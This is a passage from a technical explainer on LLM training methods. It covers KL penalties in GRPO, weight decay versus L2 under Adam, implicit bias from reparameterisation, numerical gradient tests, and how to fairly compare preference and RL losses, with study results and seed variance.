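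Putting the KL term in the reward includes those later tokens, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in reinforcement learning, recommends it. With GRPO, however, this causes another problem. Suppose all four answers in a group are right and their whole-response log-ratios are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without the KL term, every advantage is zero. Adding it makes the rewards $1-\beta$, $1-2\beta$, $1-3\beta$ and $1-4\beta$, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Because $\beta$ cancels out, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 has the same effect on this group as one of 0.1, apart from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

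In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in general that a KL term inside GRPO's normalisation changes the objective. They calculate the advantage from the original reward and then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by using RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

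All of these results assume that the responses are sampled from the current policy. If they come from an older policy, none of the four configurations that Shah and colleagues tested has the correct expected gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights each variant needs in that case. Sampling can also bias the gradient when a loss squares its KL estimate, because the estimate then appears twice in the gradient. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that using the same random draws in both places causes this bias, even though the estimate itself is unbiased.

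### L2 penalties and weight decay

Two programs can compute the same gradient and still move the parameters differently. A standard example is the choice between two ways of keeping weights small. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient $g$. Weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. Under the plain update rule they are identical:

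$$\theta - \eta(g + \lambda\theta) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta g$$

Most developers train language models with some version of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$. Suppose two weights both equal 1, $\lambda = 0.01$, and the weights' gradients have typical sizes of 1 and 0.1. The penalty shrinks the first weight by about $0.01\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$, while weight decay shrinks both by $0.01\eta$.

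Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that no L2 coefficient can reproduce weight decay under an optimiser like Adam, which scales each weight's gradient separately. The correction needed differs between weights, and $\lambda$ is a single number. AdamW, their version of Adam with separate weight decay, performed better than Adam with an L2 penalty and is now widely used. The reason for its advantage is less certain. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW makes different parts of a network change direction at similar rates, while an L2 penalty does not. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that even momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running sum, is enough to break the exact match between an L2 penalty and weight decay.

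### Multiplying a loss by a constant under Adam

If we multiply a loss by 10, both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ become 10 times as large, and the step hardly changes. This affects the hyperparameter maps given earlier for plain gradient descent. One map for IPO required a learning rate 25 times as large. Under Adam, the learning rate should stay the same, and using that map would make the steps 25 times too large.

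The cancellation is exact only if $\epsilon$ is zero. For a steady gradient of $10^{-3}$, the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ reduces the step by 0.001%. If we divide the loss by 100,000, the gradient also becomes $10^{-8}$, and the step is half as long. Few developers would rescale a loss that much on purpose, but some parameters have tiny gradients even without rescaling.

Gradient clipping is a more common cause of differences. Many training programs shorten any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, such as 1. If the gradients on two successive batches have lengths of 0.5 and 4, clipping changes the lengths to 0.5 and 1, so the second batch counts twice as much as the first. If we multiply the loss by 10, both gradients exceed the limit and count equally. If we divide it by 10, neither does, and the second counts eight times as much. Adam can't undo this, because clipping has changed the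 relative sizes of the gradients from different batches.

With any optimiser, the scale also matters when the loss has a second term, such as the SFT term added to IPO earlier. Multiplying only the preference loss by 10 makes an L2 penalty inside the loss ten times weaker by comparison, but does not weaken AdamW's separate weight decay.

Adam's insensitivity to gradient scale also makes rounding errors more important. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, describes an experiment by Barron and colleagues in which a student model started as an exact copy of its teacher. The true gradient was zero, so the student should not have changed. But rounding left a small nonzero gradient, which Adam enlarged into real steps, and the student drifted away from the teacher. The same could happen with a KL penalty at the start of reinforcement learning,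 when the policy equals the reference, although Amos notes that the gradient from the reward would often be much larger.

### Writing a weight as a square

Changing the variables that store a model's weights can also change the result of training, even with the same loss and optimiser. Suppose a model has two non-negative weights, and training minimises $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 + 2w_2 - 2)^2$. Every point on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$ has zero loss. We could instead store $u_1$ and $u_2$ and compute $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$. This allows the same non-negative weights, so the lowest attainable loss doesn't change.

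Gradient descent on $w$ always moves in the direction (1, 2), because the second weight has twice the effect on the error. From a start near zero, it reaches the line at (0.4, 0.8). For $u$, the chain rule multiplies each gradient by $2u_i$, so a weight that is already large grows faster. With very small steps, this gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 2u_i\,\frac{du_i}{dt} = -4\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

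and therefore $\log w_i$ changes at a rate of $-4\,\partial L/\partial w_i$. The logarithm of $w_2$ rises twice as fast as that of $w_1$. If both weights start at 0.0001, then by the time $w_1$ has grown 100-fold, $w_2$ has grown 10,000-fold, and training ends at about (0.01, 0.995). As the starting weights approach zero, the end point approaches (0, 1). They can't be exactly zero, because the factor $2u_i$ would then remove the gradient and training would never begin.

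Both solutions fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions elsewhere. For a new input that uses only the first weight, one model predicts 0.4 and the other almost 0. Researchers use the term "implicit bias" for this kind of preference, which comes from the training procedure rather than the loss.

The equation for $\log w_i$ describes mirror descent, a known algorithm that converts the weights with a function called a mirror map, takes the gradient step in the converted variables, and converts back. Here the mirror map is the logarithm, so the update multiplies each weight $w_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$. Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, give a general method for rewriting continuous mirror descent as gradient descent in other variables, which covers this case.

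Mirror descent also explains the end point. Ordinary gradient descent on this problem stops at the zero-loss solution closest to its start in the usual sense of distance. Mirror descent replaces that distance with a Bregman divergence, which *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) defines for a convex function $\phi$ as

$$D_\phi(a, b) = \phi(a) - \phi(b) - \langle\nabla\phi(b),\, a - b\rangle$$

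For the logarithmic map, $\phi$ is the sum of $w_i\log w_i$. When training starts very close to zero, the solution with the smallest divergence is the one with the smallest sum of weights. The sum is 1.2 at (0.4, 0.8) and 1 at (0, 1). If training starts at (1, 1) instead, the two methods end close together, at (0.80, 0.60) for $w$ and (0.78, 0.61) for $u$.

The match with mirror descent is exact only for infinitely small steps, as *Linear programming using diagonal linear networks* (2023) notes. A finite step in $u$ multiplies $w_i$ by $(1 - 2\eta g_i)^2$, while the mirror step multiplies it by $e^{-4\eta g_i}$. At $\eta g_i = 0.1$, these factors are 0.64 and 0.67. If weights may be negative, one can set $w = u^2 - v^2$. Gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ then approximates mirror descent with a different mirror map, according to *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*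 (2021).

### A numerical test for two implementations

The algebra can be right and the code still wrong, so it is worth comparing two losses numerically as well. Load the same weights into both programs, switch off dropout (the random removal of parts of the network during training), and give both the same stored batch of responses, rewards and reference probabilities. Compute everything in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Then list each program's gradient as one long vector, $g_A$ and $g_B$, and calculate

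$$c = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{g_B \cdot g_B}, \qquad e = \frac{\|g_A - c\,g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}$$

The number $c$ is the best constant factor between the gradients, and $e$ is the relative difference that remains after applying it. If the losses are equal on every batch, $e$ should be tiny, perhaps $10^{-10}$ or less, and $c$ should be positive and the same for every batch. Changing the settings may change $c$, but only as the hyperparameter map predicts.

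The test's sensitivity depends on the choice of batches. A batch with a single preference pair cannot distinguish pairwise losses, because their gradients on one pair are always parallel. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the logistic and exponential losses also have parallel gradients on larger batches, with $c = 0.5$. Now suppose the policy has moved, and two pairs have margins of 0.5 and −1 and perpendicular gradients of equal length. Then $e$ is 0.25, so the losses clearly differ.

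IPO and the truncated squared loss differ only at margins above 1, and PPO-style clipping makes a difference only with old samples. The batches should therefore include large and small margins, groups with all answers right, groups with all answers wrong, and old samples. They should also include responses of unequal length, because libraries average the loss in different ways. *What Broke & Why* reports that three popular libraries give different results for one recipe because their default averaging differs.

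Low precision can hide a real difference between losses. At a log-ratio of 0.01, the gradient coefficients of $k_2$ and $k_3$ differ by 0.5%, which is about the size of the rounding error in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Low precision can also create a false difference. Amos shows that algebraically equal KL formulas can give different numbers when two distributions are nearly equal. Double precision makes false differences much less likely but doesn't rule them out. At a log-ratio of $10^{-9}$, the true value of $k_3$ is $5\times10^{-19}$, which is smaller than the rounding error from computing its three terms separately. A test in this range needs an absolute tolerance, or a policy further from the reference.

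If two losses are claimed to have equal expected gradients, different gradients on a single batch do not disprove the claim. The best test is then a toy policy with two or three responses, where the program can add up the gradient over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. This test would reveal the error in using $k_3$ as a loss, because the gradient would be −0.300 instead of −0.347. The usual check, which moves a parameter slightly and measures the change in the loss on the same samples, would miss the error. The code differentiates $k_3$ correctly on those samples, and the mistake is treating the samples as fixed. To catch it, the programmer has to recalculate the exact KL divergence after moving the parameter.

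| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| $e$ is tiny and $c$ is constant | Equal on every batch, as far as the test reaches |
| $e$ is tiny but $c$ varies between batches | The losses weight batches differently |
| $e$ is large, but the exact averages are proportional, with one constant $c$ | Equal expected gradients, with different noise |
| The exact averages are not proportional | Different expected gradients, a wrong settings map or a bug |
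| Gradients agree but parameters don't after a step | Different optimiser settings, clipping or weight decay |

Agreement between two programs on every batch tested is evidence that they compute the same loss, but not proof, because they might differ on a batch that nobody tried. A single disagreement shows that the programs differ. It shows that the published losses differ only if each program implements its formula and the settings correspond.

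After comparing gradients, one can give both programs the same optimiser state and data order and compare their parameters after one, ten and a hundred steps. This catches an L2 penalty that should have been weight decay, or a clipping limit that affects only one version. Over thousands of steps, rounding errors can grow until two correct implementations end with different parameters, so a late divergence proves little if the early steps match.

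If the two models store their weights in different variables, their parameters can't be compared until both are converted to the same variables, but their outputs can be compared directly. One training step isn't enough to tell the methods apart here either. In the example with squares, if $w_1$ and $w_2$ start equal, both methods begin by raising $w_2$ about twice as fast as $w_1$, and their paths separate only later.

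## Testing a claimed improvement by experiment

If the gradients of two losses differ by more than a constant factor, the losses are different, whatever their benchmark results. An experiment can show whether the difference matters by measuring which loss produces the better model on a given task, by how much, and how much computing time each takes. The results apply only to models and data like those tested. Two losses that produce equally good models at 3 billion parameters may produce models of different quality at 8 billion.

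Two versions of one loss that are equal on every batch can serve as a control. Training a model with each version, using different random seeds, shows how large a gap in scores chance can produce. A new loss has to beat the old one by clearly more than that gap.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison has five steps, in this order:

1. Translate the settings of each loss into those of the other, as far as a hyperparameter map allows.
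2. Search for good settings with the same number of training runs for each loss, including the old one.
3. Use the same data, starting model and evaluation program throughout.
4. Train the best configuration of each loss again with several new seeds.
5. If the new method changes several things, change them one at a time.

The first step is to translate the hyperparameters, because the same value can have very different effects in two losses. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight preference losses on an 8-billion-parameter model, the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.0003 for NCA to 1.0 for SimPO, so comparing the losses at one shared $\beta$ would have been meaningless. The approximation that matches links near a margin of zero works better than sharing $\beta$. For the version of IPO in this study, $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, it predicts that the best $\beta$ is a quarter of DPO's. DPO's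 best $\beta$ was 0.003, so the prediction for IPO was 0.00075, and the best value in the search was 0.001. Across six combinations of model and task, the prediction was within a factor of 2.5 of the best value found, so it is a sensible place to start a search.

The starting model can matter more than the loss. ORPO's designers trained a base model directly, with an SFT term in the loss, whereas DPO normally starts from a model already trained with SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated these choices with Llama 3.1 8B and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for a judge's preference for long answers.

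| Starting model | Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8% |
| After SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| After SFT | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% |

DPO is 8.6 points ahead of ORPO when the two methods are compared as published. When both start from the same model and ORPO's SFT term is removed, ORPO is 0.7 points ahead, which is within the margin of error, so the 8.6-point gap is not good evidence that DPO's loss is better. The second row shows that a better starting model didn't help ORPO while the SFT term remained.

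### How an extra setting can win by search alone

Suppose a new loss adds one setting to the old one, and the setting does nothing useful. All configurations are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries four learning rates with the old loss, which takes four runs. With the new loss, the researcher tries the same four learning rates with each of six values of the extra setting, which takes 24 runs. The researcher then reports the best run for each loss.

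On average, the best of the four runs with the old loss scores 1.03 points above the true mean, and the best of the 24 runs with the new loss scores 1.95 points above it. The new loss therefore leads by 0.92 points on average, although it is no better. It also wins 86% of the time, because each of the 28 runs is equally likely to be the best and 24 of them used the new loss.

An extra setting can also help by correcting a poor choice of another setting. The loss $-\log\sigma(\gamma\beta\rho)$ is DPO with a redundant $\gamma$. If a researcher fixes $\beta$ at 0.1 and tunes only $\gamma$, the search can reach the best DPO setting from the 8-billion-parameter experiment at $\gamma = 0.03$. The improvement would be real, but tuning $\beta$ in DPO would produce it too.

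Giving each loss the same number of runs removes the advantage of having more tries, and retraining the winners with new seeds shows how much of the remaining lead was luck. Choosing the best run on one set of questions and reporting its score on another only partly corrects for luck, because if a lucky seed produced a better model, that model will do well on both sets even though the loss didn't cause the improvement.

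The problem is older than language-model training. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce data that another can't tell from real examples. With enough tuning and restarts, most of the models reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper. The researchers concluded that reported improvements may come more from computing budgets and tuning than from better algorithms. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) is similar work on losses that teach a model to place similar items close together.

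### How much scores vary between seeds

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Changing the training seed produces a different model, whereas the evaluation seed only affects which answers a trained model samples. A comparison of losses needs both training and evaluation to be repeated with different seeds, but repeating evaluation takes much less compute.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each on mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but 30 independent answers can't give a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure may be the distance between the best and worst seeds. In their main results, most standard deviations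 on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points. They recommend at least ten seeds on benchmarks this small, which reduces an uncertainty of 4.8 points to 1.5.

Evaluation scores also vary for reasons other than the seed. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, changed scores by up to 15 points. A score copied from another group's paper is therefore a poor baseline.

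Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
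| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

They accept only DeepScaleR's gain as robust. It is about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so it also holds on questions from a later competition. They are partly too strict about some of the other gains, because they compare them with the spread of single evaluations, and an average of ten is more precise than that. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024, for example, is about 2.6 standard errors. But the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME 2025, which is a better reason to doubt it.

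Reinforcement learning on base models gave clearer improvements. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a 500-question benchmark where the standard deviations were at most 0.5 points. However, all of these tests repeat only the evaluation, not the training. They show that a particular trained model is better, but not that the same recipe would produce a better model again.

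Changing the training seed can greatly affect a model's accuracy while barely affecting another measure of the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one fine-tuning configuration on a 35-billion-parameter model, with only the seed changed. The scores varied by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Yet the model reasoned in Greek, as intended, in all three runs, and the length of its reasoning hardly changed.

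*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reported much smaller variation. The researchers trained models to write code, using three rules for selecting test cases, and repeated each run with three seeds. On difficult problems, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion, and the three rules ranked in the same order for every seed. At the larger size, two of the rules scored 61.7% and 61.6%, which the small variation made it possible to recognise as a tie.

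Researchers therefore have to measure the noise in each experiment rather than assume a standard level. If the standard deviation between training runs is 1 point, a researcher needs about 16 runs of each loss for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. With three runs of each, the difference would have to be about 3 points for the same chance, which is larger than many published gains.

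### Eight preference losses under one protocol

The study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026, is the most thorough test of the preference losses compared earlier. It covers four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). In the main experiments, each model went through SFT on about 208,000 conversations and then trained on about 61,000 preference pairs. Preference training started from the same SFT model for all eight losses.

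The researchers removed the SFT terms from ORPO and ASFT and added $\beta$ to each. With an 8-billion-parameter model, tuning $\beta$ raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 points for ASFT. In a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT.

These gains were measured against the best run at $\beta = 1$, so part of them comes from searching over $\beta$. If all six values of $\beta$ had been equally good and scores varied by 0.8 points, roughly the study's evaluation uncertainty, picking the best would have added about 1 point. The gains are larger than that, especially for ASFT. The algebra also gives a reason to expect an effect, because this $\beta$ is inside the link, so changing the learning rate can't replace it.

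The next table gives the best result for each loss after tuning. The Llama columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the Qwen columns are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
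| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

With Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss, and the pairwise average was 5.1 points higher. The pairwise losses also all beat the pointwise ones with Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, though the averages differed by only 1.5 points with Qwen 14B. With Qwen 7B, two pointwise losses beat SimPO, a pairwise loss.

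Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the Llama results with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. If every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss, no other division gives a larger difference between the averages, and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest the test can give. All four measures reached this value at 8 billion parameters. At 3 billion, two measures reached it, but the p-value was 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

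A p-value of 0.014 means that the groups' scores didn't overlap, whether the gap between them was 5 points or half a point. The four measures aren't independent confirmations, since they all evaluate the same eight trained models.

At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise losses came last even though more configurations were tried for them, so unequal searches don't explain the result. The published grids list 112 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate for the pointwise losses and 67 for the pairwise losses, including only seven for SimPO. The gap remains when each loss's three best configurations are averaged, so it didn't come from a single lucky run. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate in the grid, $3\times10^{-7}$, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, $10^{-6}$. The range was therefore too narrow, and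 an even lower rate might have helped the pointwise losses.

### Does the choice of score matter?

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score is secondary. ORPO and ASFT use the same odds-based score but had the highest and lowest results with Llama 8B, which supports this conclusion. DPO's score, which is based on the reference policy, also appears in both groups.

A cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how the loss combines two scores. The researchers ran this test on the mathematics tasks with two further scores, and the pairwise loss did better than the pointwise loss with both. With the score from AlphaPO, another DPO variant, the pairwise loss reached 31.6% and the pointwise loss 29.2% at 14 billion parameters. With the forward-KL score from the f-DPO family, they reached 28.4% and 27.5%.

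However, in the same figures, replacing DPO's score with the forward-KL score lowers the pairwise result from 32.8% to 28.4%, a drop about three times the average gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at this size. The evidence therefore shows that two popular scores perform similarly after tuning, but not that every score would.

Tuning may also explain part of SimPO's 11.5-point deficit against DPO in Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen experiments, SimPO trailed DPO by only about 1.3 points, and its best $\beta$ was 20, compared with 1 for Llama 8B on general instructions. A $\beta$ copied from an instruction-following experiment would therefore have been a poor choice for mathematics. The models and data differ, however, so tuning is only a possible explanation for Li's result.

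### An explanation based on prompt bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of both responses to a prompt together, which doesn't improve their ranking. Some prompts have higher average scores than others, whichever response follows. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt has a score of $u = 2$ and the rejected one has a score of $v = 1$. DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so moving both scores together doesn't change it. Under the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-v)$, the slopes for the two scores are −0.119 and +0.731. Their sum is +0.612, so lowering both scores equally would reduce the loss even though the order is already right.

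On this account, a small model facing a difficult task lacks the capacity to correct the average scores, while a large model facing an easy task has enough capacity to correct them and learn the task. Pointwise losses fall behind only between these extremes. The researchers tested the idea with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units, averaging over 1,000 seeds. Without prompt bias, all the losses had the same accuracy. With prompt bias, the pairwise losses did better at intermediate sizes, and the gap disappeared once a network had more than four hidden units.

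The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but the explanation is harder to refute for language models because "intermediate" is not defined independently of the results. Llama 3B counts as too small for general instructions but large enough for summarisation, where seven of the eight losses had win rates above 90%. A stronger test would be to predict, before training, the model size at which the gap should close.

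The ranking of losses also depends on the starting model. When the SFT stage used only 3% of its data, ASFT outperformed ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest loss with the full data. The study used only fixed sets of preference pairs, and its conclusion doesn't cover methods that sample new responses during training.

### A higher ceiling or a faster start

A comparison of final scores can also mislead if training stops too early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve to the pass rates measured during each training run, normally leaving out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours:

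$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount $C$ of computing, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and $B$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ describe how quickly it gets there.

Suppose two losses start at a pass rate of 0.20 with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and the second a ceiling of 0.61, but the first takes 1,000 GPU-hours to get halfway from 0.20 to its ceiling, while the second takes 3,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first loss leads by 0.41 to 0.36. The curves cross at about 6,100 hours, and after 16,000 hours the second loss leads by 0.55 to 0.50. Someone who stopped the comparison at 2,000 hours would therefore choose the loss that does worse in long runs.

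The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model with mathematics problems. Three runs of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

Researchers compared three losses, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. GSPO clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token's. CISPO multiplies each token's $\log\pi$ by its advantage and its probability ratio $\rho$, with an upper limit and a stop-gradient on the ratio. In the initial setup, GSPO and CISPO both had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO.

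Inside DAPO's clipping range, the gradient of $\rho\hat A$ is $\rho\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is also CISPO's gradient as long as the ratio is below CISPO's limit. With the same advantages and averaging, any difference in results between the two losses must therefore come from tokens that at least one of the limits affects. For example, if a token in a right answer has a ratio of 1.5 and DAPO's upper limit is 1.3, DAPO gives the token no gradient, while CISPO with a limit of 2 still increases its probability.

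The size of that difference depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and used the rest to check its prediction. Going back from CISPO to DAPO gave a similar ceiling but slower progress, with $B$ falling from 2.01 to 1.77. With CISPO, reaching four-fifths of the total gain takes 2.0 times as much computing as reaching half of it, compared with 2.2 times for DAPO. CISPO was also less sensitive to its clipping limit, which makes it easier to tune.

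Numerical precision may explain part of the change. In the initial setup, computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without any change to the loss. Rounding errors distort the ratios, and Khatri and colleagues report that the fix helps losses like GRPO and DAPO most. Some of CISPO's early advantage may therefore have come from a greater tolerance of rounding errors.

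Most other changes to the loss affected the speed of training more than the ceiling. For example, results were similar whether advantages were divided by the standard deviation of one prompt's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. As the earlier derivation showed, these choices make training maximise different functions of the pass probability, but the difference mattered little in practice.

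Each variant normally had a single run. The ceilings were extrapolated from scores on held-out problems from the training dataset, so a method with a higher ceiling might not keep its lead on unfamiliar tasks. Few groups can afford runs of this length, but anyone comparing two losses can plot both scores against computing time and check whether the gap is growing or shrinking when training stops.
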